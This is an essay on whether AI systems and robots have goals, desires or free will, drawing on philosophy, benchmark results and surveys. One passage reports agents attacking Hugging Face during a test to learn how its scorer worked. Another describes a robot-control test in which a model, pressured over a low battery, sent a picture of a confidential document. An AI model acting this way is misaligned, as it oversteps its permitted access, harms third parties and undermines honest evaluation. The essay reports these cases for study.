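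List argues that a computer could meet the second condition even if its program and inputs fix every step, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the state of every circuit, only one next step may be possible, but several may be possible given only the system's beliefs and goals, since many different circuit states are compatible with those. He thinks possibility at the level of beliefs and goals is what matters for choice, in people as well as in machines. When we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping, we assume that stopping was an option.

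He tests the third condition by asking what would happen if the intention were absent, and what would happen if it were present in other similar circumstances. We can try this on the party planner. It presumably would not have invited anyone without the sentence about the party in its file. If the sentence had been there but the neighbours had been slightly different, it would have invited those neighbours instead. So its recorded goal seems to make the difference that the condition requires.

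List argues that we should attribute free will to something only when explaining it as a chooser is clearly better than explaining it in some other way. This excludes thermostats and chess computers, which might otherwise seem to qualify, since a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is cold, and a chess computer evaluates possible moves and picks the best. Both can be explained mechanically, and that explanation is arguably simpler. People often can't be explained this way, and if an AI system became so complex that we could only practicably explain it in terms of goals, we would have the same reason to attribute free will to it.

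List's test handles the thermostat better than MEG does, because it compares talk of goals with the right rival, a mechanical explanation. But whether a mechanical explanation is practicable depends partly on us. If engineers eventually published a short and complete account of how the party planner works, it would be strange to say that the agent lost its free will that day. List can say that only our evidence would have changed. In that case, though, the difficulty of explaining a system mechanically is poor evidence, since it may reflect our ignorance. The weather is too complex to explain molecule by molecule, and nobody concludes that it makes choices. The stronger part of List's case is the requirement that talk of goals succeed in explaining what a system does, since such talk adds almost nothing to a mechanical explanation of the thermostat.

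Another objection is that AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He doesn't claim that any existing system has free will, and he holds that a system could have it without being conscious.

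### Goals from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, rejects describing AI systems as agents. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a real alternative, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems are tools whose "intentions" people set from outside, and any variation in their results comes from randomness that developers deliberately built in. He worries that calling them agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that use them for their own purposes.

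The worry about responsibility is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether the machines have goals. An employer can be responsible for what an employee does even though the employee has wants. Rehak's claim that internal representations are entirely absent also looks too strong given Gurnee and Tegmark's findings. He also makes conscious decision a requirement, which excludes any unconscious machine, however it behaves. Defenders of the standard theory of agency don't accept that requirement.

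Rehak's best point is that the machine's goals come from outside it. An outside origin can't disqualify a goal by itself, because a daughter may get her ambition from her mother. But the daughter can reconsider that ambition and weigh it against other things she wants. If someone replaced the sentence about the party in the Smallville agent's file with a different goal, the agent would have no reason to object. To answer Rehak, someone who thinks machines have desires should look for goals that a system keeps, or that conflict with what its users ask for.

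*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that such goals already exist. An AI agent interprets a task in its own way and develops subgoals as it works, and its ultimate aims result from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. Its goals therefore needn't match those of its makers or users. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to be able to act on AI agents directly, for example by confiscating their resources, so that agents have a reason not to do harm even when it would help them achieve their goals. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the agents are conscious.

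That proposal will work only if the agents respond to incentives, and research on the gap between measured preferences and behaviour suggests that they may not always do so. We also have to say which machine has the goal, a question that doesn't come up with a mouse. A single AI system may run as many copies at once, on computers in different countries, and the copies may share a goal or work against one another. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, owned by people and run by AIs, partly because they expect it to produce units with stable and coherent goals. If they are right that we need an institution to produce such units, what present-day AI agents want may be less settled than the phrase "their own goals" implies.

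Sceptics can also accept that a machine "wants" things but deny that the word is literal. Fourie reports that Manuel Velasquez, in a debate about corporations, called a person's intentions intrinsic because they exist in a conscious mind. He held that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, either because it behaves rather like a person or because the law treats it like one. Someone could say the same about AI agents. But Velasquez's distinction assumes that real intentions need a conscious mind, and most theories of desire don't make that assumption.

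Whether a machine has goals has become a practical question for people who investigate accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities. Outside researchers wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

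On the action-based theory, this description could be literally true. It implies that the agents would have behaved differently if they had already known how the scorer worked, and that an easy chance to take the answers would have mattered less to them. Investigators could check both predictions in a simulation. If the agents attacked even when they already knew how the scorer worked, the researchers named the wrong motive, which could hardly happen if their words were only a figure of speech. People who hold that every desire involves feeling, or that only living things can have ends, would still call the language metaphorical. They could accept every prediction about the agents' behavior, because they would disagree with METR only about what a motive is.

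## How far current machines fall short of people

Someone could accept all of Dennett's and Lycan's claims about what is possible and still object that comparing people with robots is misleading, because no existing robot comes near human intelligence. This objection is strongest when it concerns the range of things people can do rather than any one skill. Machines have beaten people at particular tasks for centuries, as Descartes said of clocks. But the thirsty woman who fetches a glass of water could also sew on a button, calm a crying child, or become useful at an unfamiliar job within a week. She does these things with one body, in places nobody has arranged for her, and mostly without help. If no robot can do anything like this, calling her a kind of robot makes her sound much simpler than she is.

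How far this is true depends on how well machines cope with unfamiliar problems and places, how much practice they need, and how often a person has to step in. The answers differ greatly between software and robots, and some have changed within months.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, publishes a series of tests of how well software handles unfamiliar problems. The first two versions used grid puzzles in which the test taker works out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people average about 30 seconds per puzzle on the first version and about 300 seconds on the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first and 90.4 per cent on the second.

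The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. Players must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how ARC Prize scores each level:

level score = (human's moves / program's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human needs 10 moves, a program that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A program can take any amount of time between moves, but it can't do well by trying everything. Later levels count for more.

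People solved all 135 games, but most would have scored below 100 per cent at the launch in March 2026, because the scoring formula used the second-best of ten first-time players as its human baseline. The best program at the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored far lower, at 0.37 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

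The two scores differ mainly because of memory. A language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to choose what to write down, and it loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record gets long. Even at the setting with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this harness, compared with 35.2 per cent in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, which solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

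Which score we should compare with people's depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks that a machine with general intelligence should manage with its own notes. But the human players could remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. If we want to know how Astra does when it can too, 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure. Chollet accepted a similar point in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that general settings available to every customer are fair, while harnesses built for the test are not.

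ARC Prize also compared Astra's move counts with those of about 500 members of the public. With its memory preserved and its reasoning at the highest setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. That median covers only players who finished the level, and it is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Still, the result contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that people would stay ahead on this measure even after programs could solve the games.

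The games may be less unfamiliar now, though. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained later models on similar games. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's performance much less in these games than in ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor when one of them combined rules in an unusual way. We can't infer from this how Astra would do, but it is a reason to wait for fresh games before concluding that programs now handle novelty as well as people. ARC Prize says that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

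### Fetching the butter

A program that does well at puzzles can still fail at a household task that is simple for a person. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The robot had a camera, a map and a charging dock, but no arms, so the models never had to grasp anything. The six tasks were to find some packages by the exit, work out which one held the butter, notice that a customer had moved, wait until he had taken his delivery, plan a long route in short stages, and carry out a whole delivery within 15 minutes.

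Six models each tried every task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. Three people who steered the same robot from a web page averaged 95 per cent, without being told the tasks or the layout in advance. The robot's body can't explain the difference, because the people and the models used the same wheels, camera and commands.

Some of the failures had little to do with driving. When the customer wasn't at the place marked on the map, the robot was supposed to notice and ask where he was, which every person did but no model ever did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better view of a bag, reported being lost, and gave up.

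The 55-point gap between the averages is too large to be mostly chance, even though three people are a very small sample and, with five attempts per task, one lucky run moves a model's score on that task by 20 points. The greater limitation is that these models date from 2025, when no program could make any progress in games like those of ARC-AGI-3, so the test is poor evidence about Astra.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a more recent series of tests, shows how much a model's performance depends on the way it is connected to a body. The tests covered models from Anthropic, which published the work, and from other developers. When a model had to choose every movement of a simulated arm, it completed kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. No model ever got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.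 Legged robots need about 83 commands a second, but a model can issue only one every few seconds, so the experimenters paused the simulation while the model was thinking.

The models did much better when they could give general instructions to a separate network that had already learned to walk or to move an arm. If the woman walking to the kitchen gets credit for the walk, even though other parts of her nervous system work out what each muscle should do, then a robot that combines a language model with such a network should get credit for its movements too. The two parts of the robot still have trouble working together, though. In the arm tests, adding a language model as supervisor made the network less successful than it was alone, except on some tasks that it couldn't do at all by itself.

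### A hundred household tasks in simulation

The largest recent test of household skills is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which takes place in a simulator. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced its first 100 activities, along with measures based on how people did the same activities in virtual reality. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, in which a two-armed robot had to do 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Contestants could train their programs on 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people steering the robot by remote control. A run that met every goal counted as a full success, and any other run scored the fraction of goals it met.

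Larchenko and colleagues came ninth, with full success in 27.3 per cent of runs and an average score of 0.446. They measured these figures themselves, because the organisers retested only the top entries. On the 50 tasks that had also appeared in 2025, their trained controller's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. The comparison slightly understates their progress, because the 2026 contest allowed less time. But *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports that the previous year's runner-up had already reached 0.345 in its own trials, so the field may have advanced less than this team did.

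Results also varied greatly between tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-placed entry, which successfully made microwave popcorn at least 90 per cent of the time in three rounds of trials but chopped wood no more than 10 per cent of the time. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) disposed of glass correctly in nine runs out of ten. When it had to clean up a desk, it met nearly half of the goals on average but never finished the job. Partial scores like this can make a robot sound more useful than it is, since few people would pay for one that leaves a desk half cleared.

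Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra instead of their trained controller. Astra used the camera images to write short programs directing where the robot moved its grippers and wheels. It averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the controller. This is a striking result for a model not trained on the demonstrations, but the conditions helped it. The team picked tasks on which the controller was weak, Astra practised each task beforehand with feedback that it wouldn't have in the contest, and the simulation was paused while Astra computed its next step. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as it would have in real time, and cost tens of dollars.

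*RoboHarness* (2026) reports mixed results for a different language model on tasks from the 2025 contest. The model scored 0.87 for picking up trash, better than the four trained systems in the comparison, but only 0.40 for turning on a radio, which one of those systems did perfectly. Each task was run only five times, and a person had written separate instructions for each task.

Unlike Butter-Bench, these contests don't include a human score. The demonstrations show that people can do the tasks with this robot, but not how often they would fail on a first attempt. Even if people sometimes failed, a system that leaves nearly three quarters of its tasks unfinished is far behind the people who taught it.

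### Robots at work

Outside the laboratory, robots do best where someone has arranged the surroundings for them or where small errors don't matter. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that moving around was robots' most mature ability in February 2026. Wheeled robots and drones deliver food in parts of several cities, and driverless lorries haul ore in remote mines. An error of 10 centimetres can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass.

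Warehouse robots now pick up goods as different as books and bags of sweets. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage, works at close to human speed on each item and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Another robot, Stretch, unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses were over 99 per cent reliable.

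Homes are much harder, because the objects and their positions keep changing. The most advanced household tasks robots could do were folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. The company Physical Intelligence reported success with 95 per cent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 per cent of harder items such as jeans. One of its models could fold unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home. No robot could clean a whole kitchen after a meal, and none except specialised cooking machines had made a salad or a pasta dish. Robots usually took three to ten times as long as a person, though this matters less for someone who is out while the robot works.

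Many of the performance figures come from the robot companies themselves. Figure claimed that its robot sorted packages with 95 per cent accuracy, and supported the claim with an unedited video of an hour's work. Rivière and Denain give more weight to a result from DYNA Robotics, whose machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent and no human help. But napkins are all much the same shape, so this is better evidence that the machine can work reliably for long periods than that it can handle varied objects.

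How much robots rely on remote human help is the hardest thing to assess. Loki Robotics said that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but that a person had to take over the controls in many unusual cases. "Many" could mean one case a day or one every few minutes. A person appears to have been operating the home robot Neo when its maker showed it watering plants. While a person controls a machine remotely, it isn't acting as a robot in the sense used here, and any purpose it has is the operator's. Until companies publish how often operators take over, a robot's record at work is doubtful evidence of its skill and even more doubtful evidence that it has aims.

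### Practice and energy

Astra needed few moves to learn each game in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI had already trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The human players also had years of experience. The difference in how much practice people and machines need is easier to see in physical tasks. The demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge last about 1,950 hours, or nearly 20 hours per task, and most entrants' robots still fail at many of the tasks. Physical Intelligence says it needed under nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult tasks, but it started from a controller that already had extensive training. By comparison, an adult who has used other microwaves can usually work a new one after watching somebody do it once.

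People can generally apply what they learn to a new kitchen or recipe, but robots do this much less reliably. Rivière and Denain consider this the main obstacle to wider use of robots. They found no robot that could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on what it had already learned about cooking. A robot that needed 20 hours to learn its first recipe and ten minutes to learn each later one would learn much more like a person.

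People also use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, during which a player tries about nine games. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, which covers much besides electricity. If only a hundredth of that paid for electricity, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run would have used about 940 kilowatt-hours. A person's brain would need about 0.45 kilowatt-hours to try all 135 games, so the program would have used about 2,000 times as much, even if it had played every game. The true ratio could be quite different, and counting the rest of the person's body would reduce it, but only a very large error would remove the human advantage.

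### Cog, and the problem of hands

Roboticists once tried to work on skill and agency together. In 1992, Brooks's group at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid robot, and Dennett hoped that things would matter to it. He wrote that the aim was a robot that could deal with people in real time, take care of itself, and tell its designers things about itself that they could not easily find out by examining it. It would learn much of this from experience during a sort of infancy. Cog learned to reach towards things it could see and to turn a crank, but it never learned to take care of itself.

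Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, recalls that his group developed seven platforms. He later founded a company that sold thousands of robots called Baxter and Sawyer to factories around the world. Nobody needed these commercial products to care what happened to them. With Cog, the group ran into difficulties with seeing and reaching long before it could test whether a robot can have concerns of its own, so Cog's history doesn't show that this is impossible. Most later work, including work on the robots in the tests above, has been about getting tasks done.

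Brooks, who thinks that people are machines, is now one of the best-known sceptics about humanoid robots. He argues that companies won't teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Programs learned to recognise speech and images from large amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the signals into a form modelled on human hearing and sight. Nobody has a comparable way of recording and replaying touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

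Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. The woman with numbed fingertips is good evidence that touch makes people quicker and surer, but she did light the match in the end, so a robot without fingertips like ours might still manage many tasks slowly. Brooks and his opponents both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since his present company makes warehouse robots on wheels and theirs also stand to gain. Scientific American sets his forecast beside that of Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who six months earlier had called the challenge "a few-years-away problem".

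Roboticists' best answer to Brooks has come from engineers at Physical Intelligence, who took up a challenge set by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson had proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. The engineers' robot succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average. It unlocked a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". So learning from demonstrations, with little or no sense of touch, has gone further than Brooks's argument suggested it would.

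Brooks's forecast concerns profitable use rather than isolated successes, and nobody has yet proved it wrong. The robot that opened a lock took about five times as long as a person, and its makers didn't show it opening other locks. In the BEHAVIOR simulator, Larchenko and colleagues had Astra step in whenever their trained controller got stuck, but this combination scored zero in eight attempts at two tasks that depend on fitting parts together exactly.

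### Skill without wants, and wants without skill

The evidence supports much of the original reply. No existing robot has a person's range of abilities, so someone who hears that people are mechanisms and pictures a household robot will get a poor idea of people. But this may not tell us anything about agency, because a lack of skill is only a difference of degree, which more skill would remove. The gap may shrink quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months. Robot hands are improving much more slowly, but even if they take decades to match human hands, the difference is still one of degree.

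A creature can also want things without having these skills. A hungry mouse that presses a lever for food wants the food, or at least is as good an example of wanting as we have outside our own species, yet it would score nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A man who is paralysed from the neck down can't fold a towel, but he may want many things. Astra finishes the games in fewer moves than most people, but whether such a program wants to finish them is still disputed. Those who think that desire requires feeling, or that purposes require a metabolism, wouldn't change their minds even if it scored 100 per cent in every test described here.

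Skill does matter on Dennett's account, however, because it affects how well we can predict a robot by treating it as having wants. We would predict that a person who wants to deliver butter to the customer who had moved will look for him or ask where he is. No model in the test did so, which makes "it wants him to have his butter" a poorer guide to what the robot will do. But the mouse has wants too, because it is predictable in its own small world, so the shortfall makes a robot's wants more limited without showing that it has none.

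On accounts based on self-maintenance, another important gap is that robots don't need anything in the way organisms do. Sharrock and colleagues came close to testing this when they made it appear to a model that its robot's battery was running down and its charger was broken. They then offered to mend the charger if the model sent them a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop screen, though it may not have recognised that anything on it was confidential. We would have to make the same request with the battery full to find out whether the low battery had any influence. Even if it did, the model runs on computers elsewhere and would survive the robot's shutdown.

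Giving a program a body wouldn't close this gap, since the butter robot and the machines in Amazon's warehouses all have bodies and still fall short of people. Action-based theories don't require a body, though having one gives a program many more ways to act on a want.

Learning bears most directly on Dretske's account, which ties purposes to it. Most language models stop changing before anyone uses them, but Astra's practice sessions for the household tasks are a stronger candidate for learning. Astra tried part of a task and wrote down a method if the attempt worked. Those notes guided what it did later, partly because the method had succeeded, although the model's internal numbers never changed. A follower of Dretske might count the model and its notes together as a system that had learned. But the goals came with the task. The team also froze each session at the end of practice and started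 every contest run from a fresh copy, so one run had no effect on the next, whereas the mouse goes on learning from each meal.

Persistence matters because many wants last longer than a single action. The claim that Astra is carrying out a plan explains its moves in ARC-AGI-3 better when the harness preserves its reasoning, although the model is the same. This suggests that any such plan belongs to the model and harness together, much as the party planner's goal in Smallville belonged to the whole agent, including its file. A system with little memory may still want things. A woman with severe amnesia may forget why she came into the kitchen, but she is still thirsty, and her thirst will make her look for water again.

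## What surveys find about people's and philosophers' views

Philosophers on both sides of this debate often appeal to what most people would say. Searle expects us to agree that an automatic door only extends our own purposes, and Millikan's critics expect us to agree that the chance duplicate wants water. Psychologists and philosophers have tested some intuitions like these by asking people to compare humans, animals and machines. The results show how people use words like "want" and which intuitions philosophers can safely assume their readers share, but a common intuition can be false, so the results don't show whether a robot wants anything.

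### Whether a robot could do otherwise

In *Exceptionalist Naturalism*, Turri reports seven experiments on whether people think human action stands outside the ordinary chain of causes. In the first, 160 US residents read about a person or a computer that was about to place a bet or make a donation. In the story, everything in the causal history of the world was leading inevitably to one result, such as a bet on a horse called Pepper Run. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the person or computer could still choose something else. The median rating was 5 for the person and 2 for the computer.

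The largest experiment had 720 participants and nine kinds of subject. In the scenario, two lights go on, and physics guarantees that the subject will turn towards the one on its left. Participants rated whether it "can still turn toward the right instead". The average rating was 4.89 for a person, 4.72 for a dolphin, 4.43 for a crow and 4.27 for a cat. Frogs (4.20) and grasshoppers (3.89) scored significantly lower than people, but still well above a solar panel (3.13), a plant (3.10) and a robot (2.76). So participants mainly distinguished animals, including people, from everything else.

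Many participants didn't fully accept that the outcome was inevitable, and in the first experiment they put its probability at 86 per cent on average. Turri replies that participants who put it at 100 per cent still rated people and computers differently. But those participants gave the person a median rating of only 2, so most of them denied that he could do otherwise, though less firmly than they denied it of the computer. The experiment is good evidence that people treat humans and computers differently, but weaker evidence that they think humans can avoid an outcome they themselves regard as certain. The story also said that the computer "was programmed to" bet while the person "is going to", which might have made the computer sound less free. The story about the lights used the same words for the robot and the person, so wording can't explain the whole difference.

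In another experiment, 80 participants rated ten possible causes of a bet. They agreed strongly that a person's bet was caused by his wanting to pick the winner (6.27) and by activity in his brain (6.05), so they saw human action as part of the causal order. They also agreed that the computer's bet was caused by its estimate of the horse's chances (5.88). They were divided over whether the computer's bet was caused by its *wanting* to pick the winner. The average rating was 3.93, almost exactly neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. It is therefore an exaggeration to claim either that we would never say a computer wants something or that we say it quite naturally.

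Turri concludes that people see humans and other animals as exceptional parts of the natural world. He stresses that this describes how people view agency, not how they should, and points out that our intuitive theory of how objects move is badly flawed. List would not have to call Turri's participants mistaken, because List locates a person's options at the level of beliefs and goals. If a computer has no beliefs or goals, it has no options at that level, and participants were right about both people and the computer. But the different ratings would then depend on whether the computer is an agent, which the experiments were not designed to test.

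### Planning on one scale, desire on another

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used 2,399 online surveys to study what kinds of mind people see in different things. The surveys covered 13 characters, including an adult man, a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities.

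The ratings of these capacities fell into two groups. Gray and colleagues called one "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet's scores followed a similar but less extreme pattern. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), its agency was rated between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience about the same as a dead person's.

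Desire belonged to the experience group. Philosophers usually treat wanting as part of agency, but "agency" in these surveys mostly means being able to think, plan and control oneself. A respondent could therefore give a robot a high score for agency without supposing that it wanted anything. The grouping also suggests that many people take "desire" to mean something felt, as Strawson does.

That evidence is indirect, because the method only shows which capacities tended to rise and fall together across 13 characters. A baby and a dog have many desires and feelings but plan little, so comparing them with adults would put desire and planning in separate groups, regardless of what respondents thought desire was. A different list of characters might produce different groups, and other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead of two.

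### Robots that behave exactly like babies

Lycan thinks behaviour alone would be enough to attribute a mind to a visitor from another planet. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, asked whether people treat robots in the same way. Their participants read about a company that makes robot babies out of silicon and steel. The robots look and act so much like human babies that nobody could tell the difference, even after a whole day of looking after them. They cry when pinched and need their nappies changed. The company also makes robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. Participants then read, for example, that a bee stings both Jane, a baby, and Jane-R, her robot double, and rated from 1 to 6 whether each feels pain.

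McLaughlin and Rose kept the answers of 81 people, who mostly said that the animals had sensations and the robots did not. More people thought a real Venus flytrap had feelings than thought a robot baby did. In a second study, 170 people also took a short test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Those who passed were, on the whole, even less willing to say that the robots felt anything.

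So Lycan can't assume that most people would accept behaviour as sufficient evidence of feeling. The study's design may have exaggerated the contrast, since participants rated each robot alongside its living double after reading that the two were very different inside. Someone who met only Jane-R might answer differently. McLaughlin and Rose share their participants' doubts about the robots but see no reason to think that a Venus flytrap feels anything, so even they think people's judgements about feeling are sometimes wrong.

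They asked only about sensations, but they suggest that a robot's unfamiliar material might stop us from attributing pain to it but not "beliefs, preferences, and intentions". If so, most people would accept part of what Dennett claims about robots, and ordinary intuition would support the possibility claim better for wants than for feelings. But this is a conjecture, and Gray and colleagues' finding that respondents grouped desire with feeling counts somewhat against it.

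### Since chatbots became common

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed the US public about AI in 2021 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) describe the survey as nationally representative, with 3,500 respondents in total. Ten per cent believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, and 20 per cent believed that at least some existing AI was. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, found significant changes between the two years in only nine of the 93 items it compared. People had become more inclined to see minds in AI, especially to say that current systems can think analytically, and to see AI as a threat.

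Using a chatbot may change people's views of chatbots more than hearing about one. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its replies to three short prompts. The replies may not have misled them, since a sensible reply is some evidence of an ability to think, though much weaker evidence of pleasure or pain.

Ladak and colleagues' own study compares machines with other things more thoroughly. They showed each of 975 US adults pictures and short descriptions of 13 things, drawn from a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each one could "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it could exercise self-control. The two ratings averaged 94 for an adult human and 4 for a rock. AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays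 the negotiation game Diplomacy. On a similar scale for pleasure and pain, the Roomba, a cleaning robot, scored 5, about the same as a plate.

These figures don't measure how much people think each thing wants. Toddlers want things constantly, but they scored only about the same as Cicero, presumably because they have little self-control. Participants rated a corporation above every AI system for both agency and the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Few of them can have thought that a company literally suffers, so they may have been thinking of its employees or using the words loosely. They may also have used the words loosely when rating machines.

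Gray and colleagues' 2007 survey, in which Kismet's agency score was higher than a chimpanzee's, used different methods from the later ones. It asked about memory, communication and thought as well as planning and self-control, and respondents compared pairs of characters rather than rating each one separately. The later results therefore don't show that people think less of machines than they did in 2007. The surveys also don't measure what people think of the latest systems, because all of them predate the language-model agents of 2026, which can carry out much longer tasks than ChatGPT could in 2023.

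Moral judgements followed a different pattern. Participants rated how wrong it would be for a Tesla self-driving car to harm someone and how responsible the car would be for a bad outcome. Its average score across the two questions was 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee's and higher than any other AI system's, although Cicero scored higher for agency. People seem willing to hold a machine partly responsible without thinking it has much of a mind. This gives some support to Rehak's worry about responsibility.

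### What philosophers think

In the autumn of 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part in the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. The mechanism claim therefore has more support than opposition in the profession.

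Another question asked which groups have at least some conscious members. These are some of the answers from the 1,092 philosophers who responded to it:

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |
| Current AI systems | 3% | 82% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |

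Philosophers were almost as sceptical about the AI systems of 2020 as about particles, which 89 per cent thought were not conscious. They were much more divided about future systems, and about a third neither accepted nor rejected the idea that some of those would be conscious. So they could doubt that existing machines were conscious without thinking that machines could never have minds. Opinion may have changed since 2020, which was two years before ChatGPT. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel reports that in 2023 Chalmers argued for about 25 per cent confidence that there would be conscious AI within a decade.

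The question about machines concerns consciousness, so it bears on agency only for those who think that wanting requires consciousness. The same survey suggests that few philosophers think this. Of those who answered a question about what beliefs, desires and similar states are, 47 per cent chose representations, 32 per cent chose dispositions, and only 7 per cent chose the option that ties them to conscious experience. Most philosophers could therefore deny that current AI is conscious without having to deny that it wants things. But this question was about beliefs and desires in general, and a philosopher who thinks they are representations may still doubt that any machine has the right representations.

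Two thirds also said that the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, or at least that nothing in the example does, while 18 per cent favoured the answer "understands". Searle's intuition is therefore widely shared among philosophers, but the survey asked only about the room, so it doesn't show whether they accept his reply about the robot.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, warn that the philosophers who answered their survey may differ from those who didn't. The risk is greater for the question about conscious groups, since only about one respondent in six had to answer it and most of the rest volunteered. The survey also drew its questions mainly from English-language traditions. Bourget and Chalmers think such surveys are useful for checking claims about which views are popular, but they don't claim that a popular view is more likely to be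 true, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

### Seeing minds too easily, and denying them too easily

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. People who watch it readily see the shapes as having aims. McLaughlin and Rose discuss one explanation, that eyes, distinctive movements and responsive behaviour automatically incline us to attribute feelings, beliefs and desires. If something like this is true, the impression that a robot wants its charger is very weak evidence about the robot. The engineer who hurried to find a bottle for My Real Baby may have reacted in the same way.

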